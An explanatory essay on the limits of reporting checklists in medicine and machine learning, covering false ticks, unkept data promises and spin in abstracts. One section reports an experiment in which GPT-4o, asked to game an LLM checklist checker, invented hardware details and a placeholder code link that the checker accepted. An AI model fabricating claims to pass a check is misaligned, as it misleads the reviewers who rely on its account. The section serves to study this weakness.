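# Why checklist compliance fails to guarantee trustworthy scientific reports

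## What can a completed reporting checklist show?

A reporting checklist is a form on which researchers state, item by item, that their paper contains what a reader needs to judge the study. Many medical journals require one with every report of a clinical trial. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without one. The items usually come from a reporting guideline, an agreed list of what a report of a given kind of study must contain. The best-known guideline, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), covers randomised trials in medicine.

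Journals adopted reporting checklists to get more complete reports, and reports in journals that endorse CONSORT do tend to be more complete. But a completed checklist shows only that the authors claim to have reported each item. They can tick every box even if they left items out, gave a false account, or drew conclusions that go beyond their results.

### Why trial reports needed a guideline

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients to treatments by chance and then compare how the groups fare. Almost nobody who relies on the result saw the trial happen. Doctors read the article, or only its abstract. When CONSORT first appeared in 1996, journal articles were the only public record of many trials, as Mayo-Wilson recalled in *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* (2025). If one of those articles left out how patients were assigned to groups,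 readers had no way to find out.

Articles left it out constantly. When Hotopf and colleagues went through reports of 122 randomised trials of treatments for depression, they found one that gave any details of how the investigators had randomised. The 2008 editorial *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity, completeness and transparency* cites that figure under a heading with the words "an unacceptable scandal". The complaint was old by then. Critics were attacking the methods of medical research by 1917 and its reporting by 1934, according to the EQUATOR Network's *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (2015), which summarises work by Doug Altman and Iveta Simera. (The network collects and promotes reporting guidelines.)

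In 1994, two groups proposed ways to improve trial reports. One proposal, SORT, prescribed a rigid format, which failed in a pilot with an editor and authors, as Schulz, Altman and Moher recounted in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (2010). The two efforts led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. It was revised in 2001, with a companion paper explaining each item, and again in 2010 and 2025. These later versions list only the content of a report and leave its structure to authors and journals.

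According to Mayo-Wilson, the checklist grew from half a page in 1996 to 12 pages in the detailed 2025 version. The 2001 revision described trial registration, in which investigators enter a trial in a public registry, as desirable, and the 2010 revision made it an item. For the current version, described in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 317 people, mostly methodologists, trial investigators and reviewers, and then took the results to a meeting of 30 experts. The resulting checklist has 30 items and a new section on where readers can find the trial's protocol, statistical plan, data and code. Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed copy with the manuscript, showing where in the text each item appears.

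The makers of the guideline knew fairly early that authors could comply in form only, and some of the changes respond to authors who had. In the 2001 version, a single item covered both who could join the trial and where it took place, so an author could enter a page number after reporting only who could join. Schulz and colleagues split the item in 2010. They also reworded the item on interpretation, because the CONSORT group was concerned that conclusions "frequently misrepresented the actual analytical results".

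The best evidence that CONSORT helps is a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials. Hopewell and colleagues report that the review found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not. They add that this comparison cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse a guideline may attract more careful authors.

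### One item up close: allocation concealment

Item 18 of the 2025 checklist illustrates the purpose of a good item. It requires authors to describe how they implemented the random sequence of treatments, including any steps that hid the sequence until each patient was assigned a treatment (allocation concealment).

A trial's statistician typically draws up the sequence of treatments in advance: drug, placebo, placebo, drug. If the doctor who enrols patients can find out that the next place is a placebo, she may hold back a patient she thinks needs the drug and enrol a healthier one instead. The groups then differ before treatment begins, which biases the comparison even though the sequence was random. Concealing the sequence from her prevents this. Blinding is a separate safeguard that hides the treatment after assignment, and it is sometimes impossible, as when one group has surgery and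 the other does not. Investigators can always conceal the sequence, as Hopewell, Chan and colleagues point out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current companion paper.

That paper reprints model sentences from published trials. One trial team wrote that it had concealed allocation with "sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes". Numbering stops staff from picking a convenient envelope out of order, opaque paper stops them from reading the card by holding the envelope up to a lamp, and a seal makes early opening visible. Another team lined its envelopes with aluminium foil and wrote each participant's name on the outside, so that carbon paper inside copied it onto the card. The team also filmed the sealed envelope so that a second researcher could check it later. Assignment by a central computer or a pharmacy is a simpler way to conceal allocation.

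*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of inadequate reporting of allocation concealment. The researchers in one trial had claimed the item on their checklist, and their paper described making a card for each possible sequence of test conditions and picking one blindly for each participant. Readers learn that chance played a part, but not who could see the cards or whether the draw that counted in the analysis came before treatment. Schulz and colleagues had added the word "mechanism" to the item in 2010 to get past "imprecise, perhaps banal, assurances of concealment".

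Trials that concealed allocation inadequately, or did not describe it clearly, tend to show larger apparent benefits than trials with adequate concealment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 systematic review, pooled seven studies that had compared the two groups using a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means a larger apparent benefit in the weaker trials. The pooled ratio was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 10%. It was 0.80 for subjective outcomes and close to 1 for deaths and other objective outcomes.

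The effect does not appear everywhere. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials*, a later study of 46 meta-analyses, found a ratio of 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04). So when a report does not mention concealment, readers have reason to doubt the result, especially if the outcome depends on somebody's judgement, but the omission does not prove the result wrong. Hopewell and colleagues note that the protocols of some trials describe a sound concealment mechanism that the reports omit. Most reports still do not mention concealment, though. They cite an evaluation of more than 176,000 trials in which the share reporting it rose from 5.1% in 1966–90 to only 19.3% in 2010–18.

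### The NeurIPS checklist

Machine learning adopted reporting checklists much later. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and required societal impact statements in 2020. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) combined and expanded the two in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They phrased most questions in terms of transparency, such as whether authors had described their work's limitations, and let authors choose whether to justify their answers.

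The 2026 NeurIPS checklist template has 16 questions and now requires authors to answer each with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. "N/A" can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. Reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and the conference publishes the final checklist with the paper. A "No" with a proper reason is generally acceptable, but the instructions warn that reviewers will not look kindly on a "No" about whether the abstract's claims match the paper's contributions, or about whether an experimental paper discloses enough for others to reproduce its main results. This warning gives authors who are unsure about either question a reason to answer "Yes".

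Several of the questions concern more than the paper's contents. Authors must state whether their research conformed in every respect to a code of ethics and, for theoretical work, whether their proofs are complete and correct. These questions are better than asking whether a section exists, but authors still answer them about their own work. Others have adopted the approach despite this limitation. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language processing, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 version. The STREAM standard applies a similar idea to model reports (also called system cards), in which AI developers describe a model and its safety tests.

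### From the tick to the conclusion

In the trial with the envelopes, the authors tick item 18 and enter "page 6". Before a reader can rely on the trial's conclusion, page 6 has to contain the description, the description has to match what the staff did, and the conclusion has to follow from what the trial found. The checklist covers only the first requirement, and its only evidence is the authors' word that the description is there.

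Compliance here means having a completed checklist, whether or not its answers are true, so an editor who counts completed checklists measures only compliance. Completeness means that the report contains the information the checklist items call for. Accuracy means that the report matches what the investigators did and found. A trustworthy report is complete and accurate, and its conclusions follow from its results.

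A checklist can fail through box-ticking, which means marking an item as satisfied when the report does not satisfy it, whether through carelessness, misunderstanding or intent. The blindly picked card is an example. This is the easiest failure to detect because anyone can check the item against the paper in a few minutes.

In a worse case, the page cited in the checklist describes numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes that the staff never used, or that they held up to the light to see the next assignment. The report is then complete but inaccurate. Schulz and colleagues warned that a guideline might lead some authors "to report fictitiously" what it suggests. Model sentences help honest authors, but they also show dishonest ones what to write. Readers can't detect the fiction from the article alone, so Schulz and colleagues told editors and reviewers to consult protocols, trial registers and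 regulators' websites.

Omission is nearly as hard to see. A trial normally has one primary outcome, the measurement chosen in advance as its main test, and several secondary outcomes. CONSORT calls for results on all of them. Leaving an unfavourable outcome out of the paper entirely, known as selective omission, makes the report incomplete, but a reader who does not know what the investigators planned to measure will not notice.

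A report can also mislead when its figures are complete and correct. Suppose a drug did no better than placebo on the primary outcome and slightly better on a secondary one, and the abstract calls it promising. This is spin, wording that makes results look more favourable than they are. It appears most often in the abstract or conclusions, and many readers read only the abstract, some because they have no access to the full article. CONSORT includes an item on whether the interpretation is consistent with the results, but the person ticking it wrote the interpretation.

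Selective emphasis is a subtler problem. A report may put the favourable result in the first paragraph and the main figure, and the unfavourable one in a supplementary table where few readers will notice it or give it proper weight. Every tick on the checklist can still be accurate, because CONSORT lets authors put an item anywhere in the article. Mayo-Wilson complains that the 2025 guideline does not specify which items belong in the main text and which may go in a supplement, so readers cannot be sure of finding what matters to them.

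All of these failures last longer when no one checks the claims. Checking a claim means comparing it with something other than the author's word, and the evidence needed depends on the failure. Readers can detect a false tick from the article's text alone, but they need the registered plan to detect a dropped outcome, and may need the data, the code or the trial's internal records to detect an invented procedure or a wrong number. Outsiders who assess an AI developer's safety claims often have only the developer's model reports and its risk reports, which argue at greater length that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Without access to the models or the data, these outsiders can find that a test is missing from the account or that a conclusion goes further than the published results support, but they can seldom tell whether the account matches what the developer did.

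### What the makers of guidelines claim

The people who write these guidelines treat good reporting as a precondition for judging a trial, not as a measure of its quality. Hopewell and colleagues hold that critical appraisal of a trial is "possible only if" its report is complete and accurate. They state that CONSORT is not an instrument for assessing quality, and Schulz and colleagues rejected using the checklist to build a "quality score". A team that assigned patients by date of birth, a predictable method that invites bias, could meet the checklist item by describing the method candidly. The guideline would still have worked as intended, because readers could see the flaw and discount the result.

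The checklist is a rough measure even of reporting alone. In *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) argue that the items are guidance for writing and that researchers who use them to score papers have no common scale. One team may call a paper well reported if it meets 70% of the items, while another requires 80%. Logullo and colleagues found one exception, TRIPOD, a guideline for medical prediction models, whose developers published a separate evaluation form that breaks each item into scorable questions. Mayo-Wilson wants similarly objective criteria for CONSORT. He observes that it is easy to tell whether a paper gives the ratio in which patients were allocated, but unclear what would count as a complete account of a trial's background.

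Editors lack such criteria and have to act on a checklist that the authors filled in themselves. Blanco and colleagues suspect that some editors and reviewers take false reassurance from the mere presence of a completed checklist.

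## Do authors do what they tick?

Blanco and colleagues picked 12 randomised trials at random from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLoS One*, three journals that publish the checklists authors submit, and compared each checklist with the published paper. Only one of the 12 papers came with the right form and reported everything its authors claimed on it.

Authors filled in the wrong form for six of the 12 trials. CONSORT has extensions, which are versions of the checklist for particular kinds of trial. In a cluster trial, for example, investigators assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment instead of individual patients, and readers need information about the clusters that the standard form does not cover. All six trials needed an extension, and none of their authors used one, although the extensions dated from 2008 to 2012 and all six teams submitted after May 2015. An author can answer every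 question on the standard form truthfully and never see the ones written for the trial's design.

Blanco and colleagues checked six items in the other six papers: outcomes, generation of the random sequence, allocation concealment, blinding, the flow of participants through the trial, and losses and exclusions. Researchers who pool trials rely on these items to judge the risk of bias. In five of the six, the authors had claimed at least one item that they reported incompletely, somewhere other than where they said, or not at all. The two items on random assignment were the most poorly reported. Only one paper adequately described how the investigators had generated the sequence.

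The trial with the blindly picked card is one of these six. Suppose a researcher draws a card and finds an order of test conditions that looks awkward for the person waiting outside. The description doesn't rule out putting the card back and drawing again. It also leaves open whether each card went back into the pack after use. If used cards stayed out, anyone who remembered the earlier draws could work out which orders remained and take that into account when deciding whom to enrol next.

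The researchers may have ticked the box in good faith without doing what the item requires. They may have hidden the card from whoever drew it and mistaken that for concealment. The item is about hiding the upcoming assignment from the person who enrols participants, and they did not report doing that.

Twelve papers provide very little evidence of how common this is. With one consistent paper out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to 64%. The grading was also strict in places, since a correct description counted as partly inconsistent if it was on a different page from the one claimed. Because Blanco and colleagues compared the submitted checklist with the published text, some mismatches could have arisen during editing. On the other hand, authors who know that a journal will publish their checklist have more reason than most to fill it in carefully.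 The comparison does show that false ticks get past editors and reviewers at journals that require the form.

### Does requiring a checklist improve reports?

A form with some false ticks could still help if filling it in reminds authors of things they would have left out. The largest body of evidence is the Cochrane review of journals that endorse CONSORT, which Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarised in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. The review's 27 measures were the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four separate questions about blinding, and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of them, but only five of those differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers chose.

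The table gives their pooled results for individual items. A relative risk above 1 means that a larger share of reports in endorsing journals covered the item adequately.

| Item | Relative risk (99% confidence interval) | Evaluations | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 16 | 2,396 |
| How investigators set the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 11 | 1,843 |
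| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 14 | 2,231 |
| Scientific background and rationale | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 5 | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 6 | 638 |
| Who could join the trial | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 6 | 683 |

The remaining significant result was the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher in endorsing journals (0.38 to 0.98).

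The largest gains were on the items where reporting had been worst. These gains matter because readers need those items to judge whether the comparison was fair, but many reports are still bad. If 20 of every 100 reports in other journals described concealment adequately, a relative risk of 1.81 would mean that about 36 of every 100 did so in endorsing journals, leaving 64 that did not.

Turner and colleagues also defined endorsement loosely, counting any journal that had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. They could not find out which journals checked compliance. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and the results for allocation concealment varied widely between evaluations. The searches stopped in March 2010, too early to capture any effect of the 2010 or 2025 versions. Three of the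 five reviewers declared that they had led the development of CONSORT.

An experiment at *PLOS ONE* avoids the main weakness, though in a different field. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested the checklist for ARRIVE, a guideline for reports of animal research. The trial, known as IICARus, covered 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015. Half went through the journal's normal process. For the other half, the journal told authors by email that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with page numbers, before the manuscript could advance. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial.

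The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the normal process and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper came from, scored each one on about 100 questions covering the guideline's 38 subitems.

No paper in either group met the whole guideline, which was a very high bar. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the applicable subitems in the normal group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The only subitem that improved by more than chance could explain was the description of how the animals were kept, including food, temperature and lighting. It appeared in 74.1% of papers in the checklist group and 52.1% in the normal group.

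Reporting of the measures that protect an experiment from bias improved less, or less certainly. The share of papers explaining how the authors had chosen the number of animals rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The share saying whether the authors had assigned animals at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, but Hair and colleagues looked at this separately only after the fact and did not test the increase for significance. The share reporting blinded assessment stayed at about 19%.

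One plausible reason for this pattern is that housing details are easy to add and not embarrassing to report. An author can look up the lighting cycle months after the experiment, but she can't go back and blind the people who measured the outcome. If nobody was blinded, she can only report that honestly, and a reviewer may hold it against her.

IICARus tested a fairly weak request to complete a checklist. The journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. When authors ignored the emailed request, the journal sent one reminder and then let the paper proceed, so 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no checklist. Excluding those papers made little difference to the results. Nearly all the accepted papers went through at least one round of revision, so most authors had a chance to add any information they found missing when they filled in the checklist.

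Hair and colleagues concluded that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no impact without compliance checks. They also cite a more encouraging result from ten Nature journals, where reporting improved more than at comparison journals after the publisher required a different checklist at first revision. Those journals were not part of a randomised experiment, so something else about them may explain the improvement. Still, both results are compatible with the idea that a checklist works better when somebody acts on it. Hair and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that checking reports against a guideline during peer review improves them.

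### Promises to share data

Some checklist entries are promises, and readers can't tell from the report whether the author will keep them. CONSORT 2025, for example, includes an item on where readers can find a trial's data. "Available from the authors on reasonable request" satisfies this item, but readers can test the promise only by requesting the data.

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) covers all 3,556 articles that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. The journals required a data availability statement, and 96% of the articles had one. The most common type, in 42%, offered the data on reasonable request. In 1,792 papers, the authors had indicated that they were willing to share their data, and the research team wrote to them.

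Of these authors, 93% declined or never replied. Only 254 answered, and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data they had promised. That rate was no better than among authors who had made no such statement.

A missing reply doesn't prove bad faith, since researchers change jobs and abandon email addresses, and some ignore requests from strangers. But fewer than half of those who did reply sent the data, so unread email can't be the whole explanation. The reason makes little difference to a reader who needs the data.

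Smaller studies with different designs had similar results. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, researchers tried to get data from surgical trials. Five of the trials offered data by email on request, but the researchers followed the stated procedure exactly and could not reach any of the five teams. Promises to post data openly are kept somewhat more often. Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites an analysis of 7,750 biomedical papers. Authors pledged to make all their data public in 9% of the papers and followed through in 3%.

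The wording of the promise is part of the problem. Investigators writing on the website of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) complain that nobody has settled what makes a request "reasonable" or who decides. An author can therefore refuse every request and still maintain that the statement was true.

### What machine-learning authors answered

Machine learning conferences have collected thousands of checklist answers, which makes up for the small numbers in Blanco's comparison. But most studies of these answers analyse what authors claimed, and few compare the claims with the papers.

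*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports on NeurIPS 2019, which required authors to complete a checklist at submission and again for the final version. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with the submission. The conference asked reviewers the same question, and at least one reviewer confirmed the code in 71.5% of those cases. In the rest, no reviewer reported seeing the code, though some may have overlooked a link.

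Other answers looked odd even without a check. For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply, although only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. Pineau and colleagues found this surprising and listed the accuracy of the answers among the open questions. Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the answers had been useful for evaluating the paper.

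*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four natural language processing (NLP) conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to state whether their paper included information such as the number of parameters in each model or a link to the code, but they did not have to include any of it.

In general, the more often authors answered "Yes", the more likely the conference was to accept the paper. But papers with "Yes" to every question had a below-average acceptance rate at each of the four conferences, by between 3 and 10 percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked "Yes" without considering the questions. Across all submissions, 8.2% had identical answers throughout, counting forms left blank, which one conference allowed. The lower acceptance rate of the all-"Yes" papers suggests that reviewers judged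 the papers themselves and were not misled by the checklist answers.

Magnusson and colleagues also looked for an effect of the checklist. In earlier work, a team that included Smith and Dodge had recorded by hand which of ten items were reported in each of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, which predated the checklist. Compared with that baseline, authors whose papers were accepted in 2020 and 2021 claimed eight of the ten items more often. The comparison is biased in the checklist's favor, because it sets what authors said about their own papers against what an outsider found in earlier ones. For instance, authors claimed to include a link to code in 46% of submissions, but Magnusson and colleagues estimated that the figure would fall to about 33% if NLP authors overstated as much as the NeurIPS authors had. After the initial rise, the answers barely changed from one conference to the next.

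They recommended publishing the answers so that authors would feel accountable for them. EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, did this in 2025 with a newer form. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, then analysed the forms for 3,214 accepted papers. Even with publication, the answers contradicted each other in 15.5% of main-track papers. For example, an author might say that the work neither used nor created any datasets, code or models, and then answer "Yes" to having documented them.

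Authors who answered "No" were supposed to explain why. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao are too harsh in calling all of these poor or made in bad faith, since one of their own examples of an acceptable explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has only eight words. Missing explanations are harder to defend, and were most common on the question about whether the paper discussed potential risks, where 17.1% of the "No" answers had no explanation.

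Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically test whether the "Yes" answers were true, but they came across authors who claimed to have discussed risks and pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. As with the picked card, the ticked item referred to a passage about something slightly different.

### An automated check and how to beat it

Checking each checklist against its paper takes more time than reviewers have, so NeurIPS tried giving part of the job to a language model in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) describes the experiment. Authors could upload a draft with its completed checklist before the deadline. For each of the 15 questions, the assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, received the author's answer, the written justification and the text of the paper. Only the authors saw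 its comments and its verdict, which was either no significant concerns or "needs improvement".

The volunteers uploaded 234 submissions, some of them second versions of the same paper. The conference received 17,491 papers that year, according to *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues. The volunteers were therefore a small group, and probably a conscientious one. Even so, the assistant found fault with at least eight of the 15 checklist answers in every submission, and with 12 or more in over half of the submissions.

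Those numbers do not show that most of the ticks were false, because the assistant often asked for more than the question required and made mistakes. It mistook one author's thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up. It told another author, whose paper discussed "interpretability", to account for human subjects, though there were none. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracy and 14 reported excessive strictness.

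About 70% of the authors who answered the survey still found the assistant useful, and as many said they would revise the paper or the checklist. When they described their planned changes, 14 said they would improve the justifications on the form, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing to the paper. Authors submitted a second version 40 times. In 39 of those, they had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Some of this was surely real improvement, but lengthening a justification doesn't make the paper more complete, and the survey suggests that authors gave more attention to the form than to the paper.

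Goldberg and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if a conference used the assistant to enforce the checklist and authors tried to game the assistant. They gave a second model, GPT-4o, the authors' original justifications and told it to rewrite them in response to the assistant's comments. GPT-4o could not change the papers. It had three attempts, the same number that authors had been allowed, and it kept the best-scoring version of each justification. The researchers then ran the chosen versions through the assistant several more times, so that one lucky score would not determine the result.

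Scores went up on 14 of the 15 questions, although the papers had not changed. When the researchers read the rewritten justifications, they found that some were false. The model had described computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper or the original form, and it had made up a placeholder web address for a code repository. The assistant accepted both. It had the paper's text, so it could in principle have detected the false hardware claim, but it could not follow links, so it could not discover that the repository was empty.

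NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such an assistant could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review. The models in this test are now old. A current model would probably catch the invented hardware more often, but authors could also use one to write their justifications.

Better reading would not close the gap entirely. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a position paper, criticizes the NeurIPS checklist because it "verifies intention, not execution". An assistant that never misread a sentence could confirm only that the authors say they ran each experiment five times, not that they did. Somebody has to examine the code or records to check that, as Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) did in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, where an AI agent and human reviewers raised 20 issues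 across 36 papers.

### Why the ticks go wrong

Some authors misread the items. Blanco and colleagues quote a trial report in which a nurse "randomly opened a preformed envelope". This uses "random" in the everyday sense and does not explain how the researchers generated the sequence inside the envelopes. The blinding item in the 2010 checklist began with "If done", which could lead researchers who ran an unblinded trial to think they had nothing to report. Blanco and colleagues suggested deleting the phrase.

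Trained assessors also struggle to judge compliance. The assessors in IICARus had all passed a training course, and they agreed almost perfectly on the easiest question, whether the title named the species. But they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. If trained assessors cannot tell whether a paper satisfies an item, its author's tick is weak evidence of whether it does.

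Timing causes a different kind of error. Authors usually fill in the form after finishing the study and writing the paper, often close to a deadline, when they can still edit the text but can no longer add safeguards to the study. Many seem to look for passages in the finished paper that they can cite as answers. In the EMNLP forms, Jinnath and Zhao found authors repeatedly citing the same few sections for unrelated questions, and one form contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Space can also be a problem, as five authors told the NeurIPS team that the assistant's advice was useful but that their papers were already at the page limit. Magnusson and colleagues proposed letting authors submit the checklist, code and appendices a week after the paper.

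*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a survey of animal research, found three papers with a completed guideline checklist, and in these the authors' claims did not match the text. Some had marked the health of the animals or the assessment of their welfare as "not relevant". The researchers could explain this only by very little time spent on the form or little knowledge of animal welfare.

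Authors also face no penalty for a false answer. The instructions on the NeurIPS form, reproduced in the appendix of *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper on email agents, say that a paper without a checklist will be rejected before review, but they mention no penalty for answering falsely. In IICARus, authors could ignore the form altogether and still get published. Promises about data are also poorly enforced at most journals, and monitoring is "almost non-existent", according to the *PLOS Medicine* paper that Times Higher Education reports on.

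An honest "No" may hurt a paper's chances. NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will frown on it for some questions, and in the NLP data, papers with more "No" answers tended to fare worse, though this could be because weaker papers leave more out. An author who sees a possible penalty for "No" and none for an unfounded "Yes" may give herself the benefit of the doubt without being especially dishonest.

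These causes call for different remedies. Clearer wording would help authors who misread an item, and providing the form earlier would help those who see it too late, but neither would do much about authors who know that nobody will check. It is unclear how much each cause contributes, because these studies examined forms and papers and did not establish why individual authors ticked a box wrongly.

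### Are modest gains enough?

Defenders of checklists can fairly reply that a checklist need not make every report complete to be worth requiring. If it leads some authors to explain how they concealed allocation when they would otherwise have left this out, readers of those reports are better off. Turner and colleagues found no evidence that endorsing CONSORT makes reports less complete. The burden on a journal is also small. In IICARus, manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six, and the journal accepted a similar share of manuscripts from both groups.

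Authors also admit many shortcomings on the forms. In the NLP data, authors stated in 650 submissions that they had gathered new data but had not described how. Over half of the EMNLP authors did not claim to have discussed the risks of their work. A reviewer who reads such an answer knows what to ask for, and might never have noticed the gap from the paper alone.

This defence has merit, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The encouraging figures come from comparisons between journals that differ in other ways, or from authors' descriptions of their own papers. The randomised trial found a clear improvement on one of 38 subitems, and Hair and colleagues judged that only a substantially larger effect would justify the extra work for authors.

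An editor who wants better reports on average can reasonably keep the checklist for a small improvement. The checklist is much less useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular trial, because an average improvement is weak evidence that this trial's checklist was filled in truthfully. She still has to read the page it cites.

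## How can a complete report mislead through its abstract and conclusions?

Even when every item on a trial's checklist has been ticked truthfully, many readers see only the abstract. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found clinicians 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than a full article. Authors have only a few hundred words there and choose which results to include.

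The usual definition of spin comes from Boutron and colleagues, who published the first systematic survey of it in 2010. They looked only at trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed (by convention, a p-value of 0.05 or more). Authors spin such a trial's results if they present the new treatment as beneficial anyway, or if they draw the reader's attention away from the non-significant result. The definition applies whether an author sincerely believes in a drug or is paid to promote it, so researchers can look for spin without guessing at intentions.

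### One trial, two abstracts

The following abstract, for an invented trial, is honest:

> We randomly assigned 240 adults with chronic migraine to a new drug or the standard drug for 12 weeks. The primary outcome was the change in migraine days per month. Patients had 4.1 fewer migraine days on the new drug and 3.6 fewer on the standard drug, a difference of 0.5 days (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.6; p = 0.37). Of six secondary outcomes, only sleep quality differed significantly, in favour of the new drug (p = 0.03). The trial did not show that the new drug prevents migraine better than the standard drug.

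The same authors could have written this about the same data:

> We randomly assigned 240 adults with chronic migraine to a new drug or the standard drug. After 12 weeks, patients on the new drug had 4.1 fewer migraine days a month than before (p < 0.001). They also slept significantly better than patients on the standard drug (p = 0.03), and the 180 women had 1.4 fewer migraine days on the new drug than on the standard one (p = 0.03). The new drug is as effective as standard treatment, with added benefits for sleep and for women, and is a valuable new option for people with chronic migraine.

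Every number in the second version is correct, and the full article may well include every item on the CONSORT checklist. But the abstract no longer names the primary outcome or compares the two drugs on it. Instead, it compares patients on the new drug with themselves 12 weeks earlier. Patients on the standard drug improved almost as much, so readers can learn very little about the new drug from this figure.

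The abstract then puts one secondary outcome first and omits the other five, which makes a result that could easily be a fluke look like a finding. The subgroup result is more misleading. If the new drug did better by 1.4 days a month among the 180 women but by only 0.5 days overall, the 60 men must have had about 2.2 *more* migraine days a month on it than on the standard drug. Readers of the abstract can't work this out because it omits the overall difference.

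The claim that the drug is "as effective as standard treatment" is a subtler error. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 days worse to 1.6 days better, so the new drug could be somewhat worse, about the same or clearly better. To show that two treatments are equally good, investigators must decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and recruit enough patients to rule out a larger one. Treating an inconclusive result as evidence of equal effectiveness was the most common form of spin in several of the surveys reviewed in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017). The abstract's last claim, that the drug is a valuable new option, asserts a benefit that the trial did not establish.

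Yun and colleagues reprint an example from a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The cancer progressed at a similar rate on the two treatments (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), and the trial report concluded that the new one was "at least as effective". The trial had not shown this, because the interval allows for a rate of progression 14% higher on the new treatment. Researchers rewrote the text to remove the spin, and their version concluded that the new treatment "was not more effective". That is closer to the result but goes slightly too far the other way, since the interval also allows for a rate 26% lower.

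### How common is it?

Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials published in December 2006 and found spin in 18% of titles and 58% of abstract conclusions. Researchers have since done similar studies in many specialties. Jellison, Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals*, found spin in 56% of 116 abstracts. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) covers 93 trials, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* covers 51.

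*Do infographics 'spin' the findings of health and medical research?* (Muller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest of these rates. The study compared the abstracts and full texts of 119 trials with their infographics, the one-page visual summaries that some journals publish alongside an article. All five surveys covered trials with a non-significant primary outcome.

| Survey | Titles | Abstract: results | Abstract: conclusions | Main text: conclusions |
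|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues (any field) | 18% | 38% | 58% | 50% |
| Jellison and colleagues (psychiatry and psychology) | 2% | 21% | 49% | – |
| *Level and Prevalence of Spin* (cardiovascular) | 11% | 41% | 48% | 54% |
| *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (paediatric dentistry) | – | 45% | 76% | – |
| Muller and colleagues (any field) | – | 14% | 24% | 26% |

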